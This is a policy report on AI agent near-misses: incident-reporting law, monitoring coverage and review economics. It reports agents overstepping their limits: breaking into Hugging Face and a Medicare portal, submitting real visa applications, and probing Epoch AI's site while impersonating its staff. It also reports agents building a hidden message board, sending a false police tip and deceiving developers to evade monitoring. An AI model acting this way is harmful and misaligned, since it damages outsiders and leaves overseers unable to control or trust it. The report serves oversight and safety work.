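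A 2025 California law on advanced AI also extends whistleblower protections to some employees (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). But the law mainly concerns catastrophic risks, so someone who reports an ordinary near-miss depends on their employer's promise.

### What a report should contain

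A good report lets a stranger understand what happened, judge how close it came to harm and look for the same weakness elsewhere. The table shows a possible report on the refused deletion, with some further invented details.

| Field | Entry for the database case |
|---|---|
| Dates | Happened on 3 March; found on 5 March; reported to the developer on 6 March |
| Instruction | "Free some disk space" on a production server |
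| What the agent did | Listed the largest directories and issued a command to delete one whose name looked like an old backup |
| What stopped it | A permission check with a list of protected locations |
| Actual harm | None |
| Possible harm | Loss of the database that takes customers' orders |
| Other defences | A backup from the night before, which nobody had tried to restore |
| Set-up | Versions of the model, scaffolding and permission check; the account's permissions |
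| How it came to light | A reviewer read it in a random sample of high-stakes runs with a refusal |
| Likely cause | The directory's name misled the agent; staff have not yet re-run it to check |
| Similar cases | Search of the past year's runs under way |
| Fixes | Show when files last changed (tools team, 20 March); restore the backup as a test (database team, 10 March) |
| Coverage | 1,000,000 runs that month; a monitor checked all of them and people read 1,000 |
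| Evidence | Full transcript and server logs, saved where the agent cannot change them |

The first version of a report can leave several of these fields blank. If people wait to confirm the cause, the same thing may happen again before the first report arrives.

California's SB 53 requires far less. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. That is enough to alert an official, but another company could learn little from it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that federal guidance from October 2026 also asks companies to reconstruct what the agents did, find the root causes and prepare an after-action report.

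### Passing a case to the developer

A deployer can change its servers and permissions, but usually not the model. The developer may be able to train later models to look inside a directory before deleting it, and may know whether other customers have had the same problem.

There is no settled way to pass on such a case. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) SB 53 does require developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them. A general contact address may be slow, though, so deployers should agree on a named contact in their contract with the developer.

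The report should include the identifiers of the requests sent to the model and a transcript with customers' details removed. The deployer should send it within days and ask the developer to keep its own copy, because a developer that stores data for 30 days may otherwise delete the only full record of the model's reasoning. The deployer should also ask whether the developer can reproduce the behaviour and whether anyone else has reported it.

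This doesn't work as well for models that anyone can download and run, because their developers can't observe what happens when others run them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. For the refused deletion, reporting could include the company that wrote the agent's scaffolding, since that company may have many customers using different models.

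Developers sometimes also have to send reports to organisations that their agents have affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI emailed a general public inbox after one of its agents breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the federal guidance that Hoefer describes, advises companies to set up channels for receiving reports from affected third parties. It was published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Deployers also need a channel for these reports.

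### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main AI reporting laws in the United States or the European Union would require anyone to report the refused deletion.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
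- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Even if the agent had deleted the whole database, the loss would almost certainly have been too small to meet this definition.

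Only the fourth kind can cover a near-miss, because it doesn't require harm. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke deception. It also excludes accidents in which the model didn't deceive anyone, however close they came to disaster.

According to Fischer and Presta, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline. New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A large developer that fails to report in New York can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

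The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. These are events that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it two days to make a first report of disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

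| Law | In force | Deadline for the first report | Do near-misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Only some cases of deception |
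| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |

These thresholds exclude even some serious incidents. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

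The deadlines also start only when a company discovers the event, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. The Medicare breach happened in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before reporting it. Much of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew. The company has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

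In another case, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by at most a week or two. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time before detection, and the same is true of near-misses, because no victim is likely to report them.

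### Washington's guidance and demands

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is voluntary, but it covers much more than the state laws. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that breaks the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The guidance asks companies to set severity criteria for both, and its ten practices include notifying the government. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for sharing near-misses with the three agencies.

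These definitions differ from the ones used here. A control incident needn't cause any harm, so some events that count as near-misses here would be control incidents. If an agent followed hostile instructions in a web page to delete the database, the deletion would count as instructed under the guidance. A company that followed the guidance literally might therefore leave near-misses from prompt injection out of its reports, although the same permission check has to stop them.

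A case that Anthropic disclosed in October could fit more than one label. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. It could also count as a near-miss in the narrower sense, since the form was open to the public and no harm followed.

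The White House responded through its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports. The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned companies against "delayed notification" but discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warnings. Until that system exists, a company with a near-miss has little guidance on what to send.

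### The case for a legal duty

GovAI argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report serious failures, that independent investigators examine them or that other developers learn from them. As evidence, it points out that the public heard of the recent break-ins only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached and government testers. It makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

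1. extend mandatory reporting to near-misses;
2. cover events during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent;
5. specify which data developers must keep;
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

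The first recommendation depends heavily on the others. A duty to report near-misses achieves little if the company has already deleted the transcript, or if nobody checks whether the company fixed the weakness. The second recommendation matters because many of the known problems have come from tests and internal work.

Hospital data provide some support for including near-misses. Wei and Heim cite studies in which 82% of hospital safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1% caused a serious one. A rule that covered only serious injuries would have missed more than 99% of these events. Many of the harmless events may have been too trivial to learn from, but some could have had the same causes as the serious ones.

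Companies already share some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it adds that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. An accident such as the attempted deletion doesn't fit neatly into these categories.

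Voluntary reports can be very candid. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an example from October 2026, when the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organisations published one. Trajectory's even described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely argues that each organisation's certainty that the other would publish encouraged this openness more than any law did. That pressure is missing when an agent nearly deletes its own company's database, because no other party knows about it.

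### Objections, and how aviation handles them

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near-misses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

These figures suggest that a regulator could handle near-miss reports if companies did the triage first. The invented organisation's permission check makes about 80,000 mistaken blocks a month, so a law that required a report for every block would bring in nearly as many reports from one company in a month as NASA receives in a year. But the organisation's staff confirm only 78 near-misses a month, or about 940 a year. It would take around a hundred such organisations, each reporting every confirmed near-miss, to match NASA's annual total.

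Companies also object that they can't tell what a vague law covers. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that poorly designed reporting rules can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. For example, two careful companies could disagree about whether the refused deletion posed a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, as the federal phrase puts it, when a check was in place to stop it. Hospitals have had a similar problem. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed the patients it studied, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm.

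Aviation rules reduce the uncertainty by listing specific events. US airlines must immediately tell accident investigators about events such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. A similar list for AI agents might include reaching an outside network from a sealed test, altering the agent's own log, and attempting to destroy production data when only one defence could prevent it. A list would omit new kinds of near-miss, so regulators would have to revise it and accept voluntary reports of anything else.

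Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. US pilots have a limited safe harbour. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as they have had no violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The reports go to NASA rather than directly to the pilots' regulator, and NASA has no power to punish anyone.

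There have been similar proposals for AI. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article from the software company Emergent, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies in November 2026 to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Advice to agencies wouldn't stop people who had been harmed from suing, but that matters less for near-misses, because by definition nobody has a loss to sue over.

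A safe harbour should protect a company from punishment for reporting a weakness, but not for leaving it unfixed for a year afterwards.

Some companies may fear that attackers would learn from reports how to get past their defences. Keeping reports confidential addresses much of this concern. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its yearly summary must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Warning other developers without publishing the details is harder. In the case of the refused deletion, a regulator could tell them that agents sometimes judge a directory by its name, without revealing who reported the near-miss or what the company's list of protected locations contains.

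The most troubling objection to a reporting duty is that it penalises the companies that look hardest for near-misses. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports less burdensome to file. That would help, but a company that barely monitors its agents would still have almost nothing to report. Aviation provides only part of an answer. A pilot usually notices a near-collision, and the other pilot or a controller may report it too, but an AI company often holds the only record of its agents' near-misses and can choose not to read it.

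A duty to report near-misses therefore needs to come with a duty to look for them. Lawmakers could require companies to report a short list of severe near-misses immediately, and leave the rest to a confidential voluntary system run by a body that doesn't issue fines. They could also require companies to show how much of their agents' work they record and check. Penalties could then apply to companies that don't look for near-misses or don't fix the problems they find. This doesn't go as far as GovAI's first recommendation, if "near-misses" there means all near-misses, but it would give companies less reason to stop looking.

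### Why a count of reports needs a denominator

Suppose three companies each report every near-miss that their staff confirm in a month. Company A has the same numbers as the invented organisation.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the month | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual near-misses | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Share that the company finds | 39% | 5% | 39% |
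| Near-misses reported | 78 | 10 | 39 |
| Reports per million runs | 78 | 10 | 390 |
| Actual near-misses per million runs | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

Companies A and B have the same rate of near-misses, while Company C's rate is five times as high. Company A still looks the most dangerous by number of reports, because it reports twice as many near-misses as Company C. Company B reports the fewest and looks the safest, but it finds a smaller share of its near-misses than Company A does. Dividing reports by the number of runs reveals the problem at Company C, but Company B still looks safest until someone also corrects for the share that each company finds.

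The same error can make better detection look like worse agent behaviour. If Company A doubled the share of near-misses it finds from 39% to 78%, its reports would rise from 78 to 156 a month without any change in its agents.

The share of events that people report can vary widely between industries. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems, so 1,000 reports imply about 1,100 collisions. In US hospitals, where an estimated 14% of harmful events are reported, 1,000 reports would imply more than 7,000 events. NASA cautions that the number of reports it receives on a problem can't show how common the problem is, because people choose whether to report.

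California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The state isn't required to ask on its form how many runs a developer's agents completed or how many of those runs anyone checked. Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met the legal threshold by the end of November, so the total may be close to zero. Readers could easily mistake a low total for evidence that agents rarely cause trouble.

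A regulator that wants to compare companies should ask each one how many runs its agents made, what share of them were recorded, checked by machine and reviewed by people, and what the results of a seeded test were. Companies might plant easy cases to make their monitoring look good, so the regulator or an independent tester should supply some of the planted transcripts.

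## How much review is worth paying for

The invented organisation's staff read 1,000 runs a month because they have no time for more. The organisation could hire more readers, or decide that even 1,000 reads aren't worth the money. The right number depends on what a read costs, how often it finds a near-miss and how much harm is prevented by fixing the problem.

### What review costs

Suppose reviewing one run takes 20 minutes and a reviewer's time costs $75 an hour, so each review costs $25. A thousand reviews a month would then cost $25,000 and take about two full-time reviewers. Reviewing every run would cost $25 million a month. Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise a near-miss, and Rao and colleagues list hiring and training qualified experts among the barriers to monitoring.

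The computing for automated monitoring can cost more than the human readers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. That system inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything worrying to more demanding automated checks. If each of the invented organisation's runs used 50 cents of computing, a 20% overhead would come to $100,000 a month, four times the cost of its readers. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to the cost of deploying the agents.

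Live blocking slows the agent down, but reading a finished run doesn't. If one in ten of the organisation's 80,000 mistaken blocks a month interrupted a person for two minutes, the interruptions would take about 270 hours and cost $20,000. Stopping a whole run costs more than a single block. OpenAI expects staff who receive a highest-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

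Review also intrudes on people's privacy, most obviously when an agent handles something like a therapy app. Good targeting reduces this intrusion as well as the cost of review. Staff who read transcripts at random open 5,000 for every near-miss they find, while staff who work from the sensitive monitor's flags open about 64.

### What low coverage costs

The most obvious risk of reviewing too little is harm that a fix would have prevented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company noticed in late May but let the evaluation run.

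A second chance came on 4 July, when heavy agent activity brought down an internal service that the agents were using as a message board. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. But the people leading the response didn't know that the board existed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running on these tests, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour.

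OpenAI then had to tighten security quickly. It paused much of the work in which its frontier models could run code and, for two weeks, stopped one kind of training on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Charnock and colleagues attribute the expense and delays to the incident, but OpenAI gave a second reason for the new standards, which was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Some of the expense and delays would therefore probably have occurred anyway. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

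Searching old records after an incident is expensive too. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time to examine more than 7 billion logs. Experts quoted in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this computing at between $4 million and $15 million, and probably about $7 million. At $25 each, $7 million would buy 280,000 reads, which would take the invented organisation's staff 23 years at their present rate. Forlini adds that OpenAI may have taken the computing from its research budget, which would have delayed research instead of increasing spending.

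Late discovery also gives a weakness more chances to do harm. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Suppose a faulty scheduled job runs 1,500 times a month and causes an incident in one of every 10,000 runs. The chance that it has caused at least one incident is about 3% after a week and 65% after seven months.

Random reading produces a clean sample in about four months out of five. A manager who takes a clean sample as proof of safety might let the agents send payments, which would make the next mistake more expensive.

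### The break-even point

Reading pays for itself when the harm it prevents costs more than the reading. If c is the cost of a read, h the share of reads that find a near-miss and a the share of near-misses whose fix averts an incident, the reading breaks even when an incident costs

c / (h × a)

Suppose that fixing 200 near-misses averts one incident on average. Reviewing another 1,000 runs, chosen at random from those the sensitive monitor flagged, costs $25,000 and finds about 16 near-misses, or about $1,600 each. This review pays for itself if an average incident costs more than about $320,000. Reviewing 1,000 runs drawn from all runs finds 0.2 near-misses on average, or $125,000 each, and pays for itself only if an average incident costs more than $25 million.

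These averages mix runs that are well worth reading with runs that aren't. The table separates them for the same invented monitor, counting a run as high-scoring if the strict monitor would flag it.

| Runs | Number a month | Near-misses among them | Reading cost per near-miss | Incident cost at which reading breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, flagged | 626 | 128 | $120 | $24,000 |
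| Other runs, flagged with a high score | 974 | 24 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Other runs, flagged with a low score | 8,558 | 8 | $27,000 | $5.3 million |
| High-stakes, not flagged | 49,374 | 32 | $39,000 | $7.7 million |
| Other runs, not flagged | 940,468 | 8 | $2.9 million | $590 million |

If an average incident costs $1 million, the organisation should read everything in the first two rows. Reading these 1,600 runs a month costs $40,000 and finds 152 of the 200 near-misses. The present limit of 1,000 reads is too low, but reading all 10,158 flagged runs would be wasteful.

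The calculation leaves out the cost of the fixes. If each fix took $1,000 of an engineer's time, the break-even point for the first row would rise from $24,000 to about $220,000, so the organisation might save more by reducing the cost of fixes than by reading faster.

A company that counts only its own losses will pay for too little review, because it leaves out harm to other people. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI would have borne the whole cost of a delay, but Hugging Face and others bore part of the cost of the break-in.

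### Why some random reading is still worth buying

The table counts each find as a single case, and on that basis hardly anyone should read runs that the monitor didn't flag. But a random read is most valuable when it reveals a kind of failure that no monitor was built to catch.

Suppose that half of the 32 near-misses a month in unflagged high-stakes runs have the same cause, which the monitor can't recognise. Reading 100 of these runs a month costs $30,000 a year and gives staff a 32% chance of finding at least one near-miss with that cause during the year. They can then write a rule that flags the rest, about 190 over the following year. On average, the review costs about $480 for each near-miss the rule flags, compared with $39,000 for each one staff find by reading. This advantage would disappear if every near-miss the monitor missed had a different cause.

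Hospitals provide some evidence that different methods of finding problems catch different ones. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites a comparison in which the events reported by staff hardly overlapped with those reviewers found in patient records. The records more often revealed problems with doctors' care. An organisation relying only on staff reports would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing these problems.

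### Whether near-misses foretell accidents

The figure of one in 200 is a guess, and everything in the table depends on it. If only one near-miss fix in 2,000 averts an incident, every break-even point rises tenfold. Safety researchers have argued for decades about how closely near-misses and accidents are connected.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded from accident records that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that the ratio was fixed and that small and large accidents had the same causes. If both were true, a company could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents and measure its progress by counting them.

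Later research has not supported the fixed ratio, and Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio against them. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) found that the proportions of mild and severe outcomes varied widely in emergency department visits and medication errors, and that British road accidents also contradicted the idea. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that researchers hoped for a fixed ratio because serious harm is so rare that it takes a long time to measure whether a safety measure has reduced it, but the study found no such ratio. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near-misses for each serious medical accident, far more than Heinrich's 300.

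A ratio of near-misses to accidents doesn't measure how many accidents a fix prevents, so neither Heinrich's 300 nor the figure of 7,700 belongs in the calculation. If the organisation used them anyway, random reading of flagged runs would break even at about $480,000 with 300 and about $12 million with 7,700.

Whether minor and serious incidents share causes matters more for that than the ratio between them, and the evidence is mixed. A former safety director at General Motors told Safety+Health, in *Examining the foundation*, that the hazards that killed workers there had nothing to do with those that caused sprains and strains. He found that belief in Heinrich's triangle made it harder to convince senior managers of this. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* reports that the aviation and nuclear industries widely accept that smaller incidents precede every major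 one and that studying them reveals weaknesses, but wide acceptance doesn't test the claim. Research on railways has supported shared causes, but the emergency department study notes that health care still needs such research.

PSQH's *Common Cause Analysis* reports that OhioHealth, a hospital group, looked for causes its medication errors shared, fixed them, and halved safety events involving high-risk drugs over three years. Other changes during those years may have contributed.

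The most useful evidence comes from mining. US mines must report certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes after discovery. Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* compared these reports with deaths at 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012. Each extra event without an injury was associated with an 8% higher chance of a death at the same mine the following year. Adjusting for hours worked and injuries reduced this to 2%, so much of the original link probably arose because busier mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths.

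The 2% was still statistically significant, but the number of less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. This may be because the events on the list could easily have killed someone, whereas many minor injuries could not. If so, General Motors' experience and the mining results fit together: an event is a useful warning if it could have ended in the kind of accident one wants to prevent. (The study shows only that the events and deaths went together, not that investigating a roof fall saves a life.)

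Many near-misses by AI agents meet this condition. The attempted deletion would have been an incident on any server without the permission check, because the agent would have issued the same command for the same reason. But an agent that sends a stray test email reveals little about the risk to the database. The organisation should therefore stop applying the one-in-200 rate to every near-miss. If fixes avert an incident for one in 50 high-stakes near-misses but only one in 5,000 of the others, flagged high-stakes runs are worth reading once an incident costs $6,000. Other runs with a high score are worth reading only once an incident costs about $5 million.

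### Setting the level

How much people read should therefore depend on what agents can do, not on how many runs they complete. If the customer-service agents can only draft replies, the organisation can double their runs without adding readers, but it needs more readers if a dozen agents gain the power to send payments. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and the organisation can use that list to decide which runs belong in the high-stakes group.

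Reading more runs is a poor substitute for other defences against the most severe harms. Reading every unflagged high-stakes run would cost about $1.2 million a month and would still find each near-miss only after it happened. Requiring a second person to confirm any command that deletes production data would probably cost much less.

Staff should review more of an agent's activity after any change to its model, tools or permissions. Charnock and colleagues recommend targeted investigations after material changes and serious incidents, because developers keep giving models new tools, permissions and work. In August, after OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability, it extended monitoring from training and tests to everything the model did with tools.

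An ordinary deployer could reasonably start by reading 300 random runs by the changed agents, which would cost $7,500. If they contain no near-misses, the true rate is probably below 1%. A job that runs 1,500 times a month could still have as many as 15 near-misses in that time, so staff should keep reading if the agents can do serious damage.

The organisation should reduce review only after measuring how many more near-misses it would miss. A month with few reported near-misses isn't enough evidence, because a broken monitor could produce the same result. In the earlier seeded test, staff read 800 of 1,120 flagged runs and caught 39 of 100 planted cases. If they read only 400, they would catch about 20 planted cases and miss about 160 real near-misses a month instead of 120. But if a better filter removed half the false alarms without losing any real near-misses, staff could review the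 same share of flagged runs by reading only about 440.

A large enough repeat of the seeded test would show whether the new filter had kept the near-misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 39% to 30%, staff would need about 430 planted cases before the change and another 430 after it. A team that can't run a test that large should keep reviewing at the old level, at least for high-stakes runs.

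### Small deployers and large developers

A small company whose agent completes 2,000 runs a month would have about five near-misses a year at the invented rates. The sensitive monitor would flag about 20 runs a month, and one person could read them all in a day for $500. The company should therefore read every flag, and it doesn't need elaborate triage.

Five near-misses a year are too few for a small deployer to learn much about its own rate, and it doesn't have the staff to build and test monitors. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. A small deployer should ask its supplier for measured recall, and spend most of its effort on narrow permissions and on backups it has practised restoring. It should also be more cautious than the break-even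 figures imply, since losing a database might put it out of business.

A large developer has reason to read far more, because a fix to its model can protect every customer. If one fix prevents an incident at each of 100 customers, and the developer counts their losses as well as its own, random reading breaks even when each incident costs $250,000 instead of $25 million. The developer also tests the most capable models with reduced safeguards, and a mistake in those tests can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

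Large developers can afford to have someone check their monitoring. At $75 an hour, the three weeks that one METR employee spent testing Anthropic's monitoring would cost about as much as 360 reads. Anthropic's staff time would add to that, but a single flaw in a monitor can hide more near-misses than 360 reads would find.
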